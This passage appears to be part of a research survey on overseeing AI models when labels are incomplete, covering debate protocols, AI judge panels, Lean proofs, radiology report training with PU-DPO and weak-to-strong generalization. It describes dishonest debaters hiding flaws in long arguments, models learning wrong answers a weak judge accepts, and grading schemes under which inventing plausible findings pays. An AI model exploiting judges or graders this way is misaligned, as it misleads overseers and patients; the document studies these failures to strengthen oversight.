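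The single adviser is also a weak baseline in many of these comparisons. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that researchers typically assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and that in experiments with people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A good model that chose its own answer would be right more often. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser choose, so their comparison is fairer. But a more capable adviser isn't necessarily safer, because it can argue better for a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

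AI judges gained less consistently from debate than people did in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Weak judges may do better when the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers tried to resolve their disagreement together, and this method beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The advantage was clearest for the weakest judges, while stronger judges made better use of debate.

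### Arguments too long to search for a flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that had to be wrong somewhere, but neither side could find the mistake. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

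Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number. Mathematicians have tests that prove it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without finding the factors. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof must also contain a mistake. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because factoring is famously hard. But the physics arguments were much harder to tell from honest ones.

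Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the false step, and otherwise can't tell the argument from a correct one.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate*, no one has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each claim a probability of 50%. The prover doesn't know which claim is true, so it can't reliably show that either figure is too low, and its argument fails.

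The researchers prove that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. They have since corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft. However, an estimator can also defeat some true claims by assigning slightly too low a probability to many steps. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99% probability, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%.

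An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. If it can't find one, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. In keeping out false claims, the protocol would also reject some real findings that annotators missed. The experiments described above used simpler kinds of debate, so they don't show how often this would happen.

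### Which extra claims can a debate settle?

Debate is best suited to claims that rest on evidence someone can quote. For example, a debater defending the chatbot's claim about fatigue after Rocky Mountain spotted fever could have looked for a medical paper describing such patients and quoted the relevant sentence. The fact-checker who rejected the claim could then have confirmed the quotation in a minute.

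According to Elasky and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could quote from a story the judge hadn't read. This advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, so part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than weighing it better.

A claim that rests on perception is harder to debate. A radiologist may recognize a faint shadow as a tumor because she has seen thousands of earlier films, and a model may do so because it was trained on a million. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably confident in many cases where they can't give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Two debaters could describe the edge of the shadow accurately, and the judge still wouldn't know whether such edges usually indicate a tumor.

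Some perceptual claims contain a part that people can check. In Duggan and colleagues' study, one radiologist persuaded two others that a heart was enlarged after measuring it. But a debate can't supply information that the image lacks. A flat photograph, for example, may not show whether a retina is swollen. And when the judge can't tell which side is right, debaters have an incentive to give the answer a person would believe, as does a reporter trained on human labels.

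### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from answers that only rule out an option.

Suppose each question has *K* possible answers and a different specialist is responsible for each. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in that specialist's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option, and the researchers record whether the model had avoided it. If *q* is the share of these questions on which it had, its estimated accuracy is

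*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

This works because a wrong answer has a 1 in (*K* − 1) chance of being the option that the specialist ruled out. With four options, specialists catch a third of the model's wrong answers. If the model picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time, then 30% of its answers are wrong and its accuracy is 70%.

These labels contain less information than correct answers, so researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many of them. That factor is 3.9 in the example and 12.4 with ten options. With 200 labels and four options, the 95% confidence interval around 70% would run from about 58% to 82%.

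The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, which is why the researchers choose the specialist at random. A hospital would be more likely to ask whichever specialist seemed most relevant, and that specialist's field may also be the wrong answer the model is most likely to give. If specialists caught half of the model's wrong answers instead of a third, the formula would give an accuracy of 55% for a model that is really 70% accurate.

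The formula also assumes that specialists never rule out the right answer. If a cardiologist wrongly ruled out heart disease in an unusual case where the model had recognized it, the cardiologist's mistake would count against the model. The formula also gives only an accuracy rate for a set of questions, so apart from the claims that specialists have correctly ruled out, it doesn't show which claims are true and which are false.

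### How much is a panel of models worth?

Language models are much cheaper than specialists, so a developer might instead ask several of them to vote on each extra claim. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. The basic formula compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

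overlap = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected total of 82%. If the actual total were 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, the overlap would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probabilities that the models give each answer and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

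One study found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

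More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one of them is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time. The number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is roughly

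*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. For these three it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten judgments from five smaller models using two different prompts, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5.

Wrong labels could explain part of the overlap in the strongest models' errors. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges each make unrelated errors on 4% of the items. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46, because all three would usually disagree with the same wrong labels. Anyone who gave the models' agreement less weight because of this correlation would be discounting some correct findings that the annotators missed.

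*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families against stronger labels, the majority view of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though some of these sentences were ambiguous. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel.

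Adding weaker models to a panel makes it more varied but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

### Claims that come with a machine-checkable proof

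In mathematics, a person can sometimes accept a model's claim without trusting any model's judgment. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean is a program that checks proofs written as computer code. Lean checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician or an AI wrote it, even if it is millions of lines long.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

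People still have to check that the code proves what the manuscript claims. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

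A proof can also be valid but prove something other than the claim. Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. Reading a statement is usually much easier than reading its proof, but not always. The statement of one recently proved theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked them all.

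Lean can check a proof because the proof contains everything the check requires. Most claims about the world can't be checked this way, because their truth depends on something outside the file. Whether an X-ray report is correct, for example, depends on the patient's body. A program can confirm that a heart 15.4 centimeters wide in a chest 28 centimeters wide counts as enlarged, because 15.4 is more than half of 28. But arithmetic can't confirm that the model measured from the edges of the heart and not from the edge of a shadow beside it.

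## What does training on incomplete labels teach a model to report?

A model rewarded for matching incomplete labels can learn to leave out what annotators leave out. If developers instead reward it for thoroughness, and the people judging it can't check its claims, it can learn to add plausible inventions.

### When does it pay to mention a finding?

Suppose a model drafting X-ray reports is unsure whether a heart is enlarged. It scores 0 if it writes nothing about the heart. If it mentions an enlarged heart, the score depends on the grader:

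| The model mentions an enlarged heart, and... | Program that compares drafts with reports | Reviewer who can't read X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| the heart is enlarged and the report mentions it | +1 | +1 |
| the heart is enlarged but the report omits it | −1 | +1 |
| the heart is normal | −1 | +1 if the claim sounds plausible, otherwise −1 |

Let *q* be the probability that the heart is enlarged, and *m* the share of enlarged hearts that reports mention. With the program, reporting an enlarged heart scores *qm* − (1 − *qm*) on average, which is above 0 only if *q* is greater than 1/(2*m*). If the reviewer accepts every true claim and a share *a* of false ones, the average score is *q* + (1 − *q*)(2*a* − 1), which is above 0 only if *q* is greater than (1 − 2*a*)/(2 − 2*a*).

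| Grader | Mentioning the heart pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Program, complete reports | 50% |
| Program, reports mention 56% of enlarged hearts | 89% |
| Program, reports mention 40% of enlarged hearts | Never pays |
| Reviewer who accepts 10% of false claims | 44% |
| Reviewer who accepts 40% of false claims | 17% |
| Reviewer who accepts 70% of false claims | Always pays |

In Kobayashi and colleagues' study of CheXpert, the original reports mentioned 56% of enlarged hearts. If reports mentioned only 40%, even a model that was certain of an enlarged heart would score higher by leaving it out. With the reviewer who most readily accepts false findings, an invented finding scores 0.4 points on average, so the model maximizes its score by inventing as many as it can.

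Developers could make the program fairer by lowering the penalty for an unmatched claim. If radiologists mention 56% of enlarged hearts, a penalty of 0.39 instead of 1 brings the break-even point back to 50%. But suppose they mention 80% of markedly enlarged hearts and only 20% of mildly enlarged ones. With the same penalty, mentioning a markedly enlarged heart would raise the program's expected score whenever the probability was above 35%, while mentioning a mildly enlarged one would always lower it.

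Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, note that training on human ratings works very well when raters can tell good behavior from bad. When they can't, a model can learn to produce bad work that gets accepted. The math model learned to write wrong solutions that its judge accepted, although that judge was a weaker AI model and not a person.

### Training on reports made models miss more

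Kobayashi and colleagues trained three medical models to reproduce radiologists' reports, using CheXpert and a second dataset, MIMIC-CXR. The models could already write reports, so the researchers could compare their sensitivity before and after. These figures combine pleural effusion, atelectasis and enlarged hearts:

| Model | CheXpert, before | CheXpert, after | MIMIC-CXR, before | MIMIC-CXR, after |
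|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 72.6% | 65.8% | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| MedGemma | 81.6% | 65.8% | 83.3% | 62.8% |
| NV-Reason | 84.9% | 64.5% | 86.7% | 62.5% |

The test counted only findings that a report had explicitly described as present or absent, so the models were missing things that radiologists had written down. Specificity rose in five of the six comparisons, which suggests that the models had become less likely to mention findings. Their wording also became much closer to the radiologists', so a developer who looked only at text similarity would have seen a clear improvement.

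On CheXpert, F1 scores fell most for the findings that reports often omit, by 10 to 15 points for atelectasis and 6 to 10 for enlarged hearts. They hardly fell or rose for effusion, which reports omit much less often. The pattern was less regular on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers also suspect that training suppresses rarer findings more, because the model sees fewer reports that mention them.

### Treating a missing label as "unknown"

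*Positive-unlabeled learning* treats a missing label as "unknown" instead of "no". Films whose reports mention a finding count as labelled positives. The rest are unlabelled, a mix of films without the finding and hidden positives. The method requires a *class prior*, *α*, which is the share of all films that really have the finding. It also assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so every enlarged heart is equally likely to be reported.

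Training tries to reduce a model's average *loss*, a number that is higher when its output is worse. With complete labels, this would be

*R* = *αR*<sub>P</sub>⁺ + (1 − *α*)*R*<sub>N</sub>⁻,

where *R*<sub>P</sub>⁺ is the average loss on positives for failing to report the finding, and *R*<sub>N</sub>⁻ is the average loss on the other films for reporting it. Nobody can calculate *R*<sub>N</sub>⁻ directly, because nobody knows which unlabelled films are hidden positives. But we can calculate *R*<sub>X</sub>⁻, the average loss if we treat the finding as absent from every film. A share *α* of those films are positives, so

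*R*<sub>X</sub>⁻ = *αR*<sub>P</sub>⁻ + (1 − *α*)*R*<sub>N</sub>⁻,

where *R*<sub>P</sub>⁻ is the average loss on positives when we wrongly treat them as negatives. Solving this for (1 − *α*)*R*<sub>N</sub>⁻ and substituting gives

*R* = *αR*<sub>P</sub>⁺ − *αR*<sub>P</sub>⁻ + *R*<sub>X</sub>⁻.

The last term penalizes the model whenever it mentions the finding. The middle term cancels that penalty on films that have the finding. If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, they can be used to estimate both terms that concern positives. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) derives the same correction for training language models on users' feedback.

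Suppose 30 of 100 films show an enlarged heart and the reports mention 15 of them. Counting each mistake as a loss of 1, three models would score as follows:

| Model | Mistakes if blanks count as "no" | True mistakes | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions all 30 enlarged hearts and no others | 15 | 0 | 0.3 × 0 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.30 = 0 |
| Mentions a random half of the 30 | 15 on average | 15 | 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.15 |
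| Never mentions an enlarged heart | 15 | 30 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 0 + 0 = 0.30 |

If blank labels count as "no", a perfect model scores no better than one that never mentions the heart. The corrected estimate gives the true error rate for all three.

### Pairs of reports that differ in one finding

A report covers many findings, so a single score for the whole text gives a model little information about which sentence to change. Kobayashi and colleagues' method, PU-DPO, instead uses pairs of reports that differ in one finding. The model drafts a report, and a separate language model edits the draft into two versions. For example, one mentions a small effusion on the left, and the other doesn't mention an effusion.

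The method builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred text more likely and a rejected text less likely. Let π(*a*⁺) and π(*a*⁻) be the probabilities that the model gives to the versions with and without the finding, and π₀ the same probabilities before this training. The model's preference for the version with the finding is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = *β*[log(π(*a*⁺)/π₀(*a*⁺)) − log(π(*a*⁻)/π₀(*a*⁻))]

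and *β* is a fixed scaling number. The loss is −log *P* when the finding is present and −log(1 − *P*) when it is absent. Ordinary DPO treats every unlabelled film as if the finding were absent, so it trains the model to prefer leaving out hidden positives. PU-DPO puts the same two losses into the corrected formula.

A radiologist checked 70 of the pairs and judged nearly all usable. But the preferred version described the finding correctly in only 14 of the 20 pairs where the original report mentioned it. The main reason was that the original reports were more certain than the film seemed to justify, perhaps because their authors had seen other views of the chest. PU-DPO assumes that every finding a report mentions is real, so it can't correct these errors.

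### More findings, and more false ones

To test the correction, the researchers took films with explicit labels and deleted the finding from a random share of the positive reports. They compared PU-DPO with ordinary DPO and with Dr-DPO, a method designed to tolerate wrong preferences in general. With 30% of positives hidden, the results were:

| Finding | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
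| Pleural effusion | Ordinary DPO | 73% | 93% |
| Pleural effusion | Dr-DPO | 63% | 97% |
| Pleural effusion | PU-DPO | 76% | 95% |
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary DPO | 68% | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | Dr-DPO | 69% | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | PU-DPO | 78% | 87% |

For enlarged hearts, PU-DPO had 10 points more sensitivity than ordinary DPO and 4 points less specificity. That is a good trade in this test, where about half of the films had the finding. It looks worse for the 195 films in the CheXpert study whose reports didn't mention an enlarged heart, because only 14 of them showed one. With the same changes in sensitivity and specificity, the model would find one or two more enlarged hearts among those films and wrongly flag about seven more normal ones.

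On real reports, the correction raised sensitivity by 1 to 5 points in all six combinations of model and dataset. Specificity fell by 1 to 3 points in four of them and barely changed in the other two. Those tests again used findings that the reports had stated explicitly. To test findings that reports had omitted, the researchers used the 500 films read by five radiologists. The correction helped the models recover omitted atelectasis but not enlarged hearts, and the researchers consider the sample too small for firm conclusions.

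### If radiologists omit the subtle cases

The central assumption failed for enlarged hearts, because the images of reported and omitted cases differed (*p* = 0.016). Effusion showed no such difference, but the comparison included just 20 omitted effusions, so this is only weak evidence that the assumption holds there.

The assumption matters because the correction uses labelled positives to stand in for hidden ones. Suppose half of the 30 enlarged hearts in the earlier example are markedly enlarged and half mildly, and the reports mention 12 of the marked cases and 3 of the mild ones. A model that misses every mildly enlarged heart makes 15 mistakes in 100 films. But it misses only 3 of the 15 labelled hearts, so the method estimates its error rate at 6% instead of 15%. (The formula itself gives −3%, but PU-DPO doesn't let the estimated loss on negatives fall below zero.) Training therefore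 penalises the model too little for missing subtle cases.

Kobayashi and colleagues partly address this by dividing findings into subtypes, such as small effusions on the left or right, each with its own class prior. This allows for reports that mention some subtypes more often than others. But the assumption still has to hold within each subtype, and "mild cardiomegaly" was a single subtype. If radiologists leave out mildly enlarged hearts mainly in intensive care, the omitted cases will still differ from the reported ones.

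The class prior is also hard to know. The researchers estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled films. If 40% of labelled films but only 4% of unlabelled ones score above a high threshold, at most about 10% of the unlabelled films are positives. This limit again assumes that hidden positives resemble labelled ones. If they are subtler, fewer will reach the threshold, and the estimate can be too low.

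To see what a wrong prior does, the researchers hid 20% of the effusions in a dataset where half the films had one:

| Class prior used | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69% | 96% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 76% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 81% | 93% |

After the deletions, 40% of the films still had a label, so a prior of 0.4 means assuming that no effusions are hidden. As expected, the result matched ordinary DPO. The paper recommends a slightly high prior in one place but calls a low one the safe choice in another. The better choice depends on how common the finding is. If 100 of 1,000 patients have an effusion, raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.6 would lead the model to find about 5 more effusions and report about 18 more that aren't there.

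### Can a strong model do better than its labels?

PU-DPO corrects for one known kind of error. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a capable model might correct its annotators' errors without being told what they are. They used a weaker AI model, the supervisor, in place of human annotators. They trained the supervisor on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels. They use the term *weak-to-strong generalization* for cases where the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor.

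They measured success as the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. As EleutherAI's *weak to strong* points out, a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, flaws included, scores 0.

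On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. An extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised recovery on the language tasks to nearly 80%.

An overseer couldn't calculate any of these figures for tasks that nobody can check, because doing so requires correct labels. They could measure only how often the student agrees with its supervisor, and high agreement may mean that the student has copied the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found signs of this. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would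 have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment also requires correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. That is encouraging, but the researchers warn that human errors may be easier to imitate. A future model will probably know a lot about how people behave, while GPT-4 may have known little about the mistakes a small language model makes.

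### When the student copies the errors

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarizes earlier theory in which a student model surpasses its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. If a radiologist occasionally overlooks an enlarged heart for no particular reason, a model has no pattern to copy and may learn to report such hearts anyway. But it can learn to repeat habitual omissions, like those in intensive care.

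Training a student model on more of its teacher's labels can make it copy more of the teacher's errors. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyzed a simple statistical model in which teacher and student have the same abilities. The student outperformed its teacher only with an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. With too few it learned too little, and with too many it also learned the teacher's noise. They cite a large study of language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

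In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) examined a second approach, in which the strong model first revises the weak labels. In their mathematical framework, both this approach and direct training leave an error that more data cannot remove. They describe an idealized procedure that would remove the error, but say the procedure may not be practical.

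Li and Cai (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't show how useful it will be, because its usefulness depends on which of its errors the student inherits. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and supervisor answers, but different correct answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. A developer can't tell which situation they are in from unlabelled data, but can with some correct labels. The proofs cover a simple class of learners, so they may not carry over exactly to language models.

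### Learning which labels to trust

A student could also use weak labels only where it needs them. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a strong model to predict whether it knew the answer to each question. Where it probably did, they used its own answer as the label. Elsewhere they used the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the share of the gap that Qwen-14B recovered with GPT-2 as its supervisor:

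| Training method | Science questions (SciQ) | Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | Commonsense reasoning (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels alone | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Reinforcing confident answers | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective use of weak labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |

The −11% means the student became less accurate than its supervisor (62.2% against 64.9%). Reinforcing a model's confident answers also reinforces the ones that are wrong. The selective method avoided this, but it required correct answers from other datasets to train the model to identify when its answers were correct.

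Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used the supervisor's internal activity instead. They trained a small network to predict from it whether each weak label was correct, then trained the student only on the most trusted labels. On general knowledge questions, Qwen3-14B reached 87.1% accuracy with these labels, 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% with correct ones. On chess puzzles, the same student solved 44.1% after training on the supervisor's trusted moves and 39.9% after training on the dataset's solutions. The supervisor solved only 6.9% itself. The method was less successful with another family of models, whose largest student solved 41.5% of the puzzles with trusted moves and 54.5% with the dataset's solutions.

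The chess test also uncovered errors in the reference labels. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the dataset's solution and were counted as wrong. The researchers evaluated these moves with Stockfish, a powerful chess program, and found that many were stronger than the official answer. Replacing them with the official answers made the students slightly worse. Few fields have a tool that can check answers as reliably as Stockfish does in chess.

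The network that predicts trust must be trained on correct labels. It worked on new datasets with the same type of question but less well on other types of task. If developers trained it on radiologists' reports, it would learn to give low trust scores to true findings that the reports omit. It also favored easy chess puzzles, so a similar filter for X-rays might discard the difficult films that are most useful for finding omissions.
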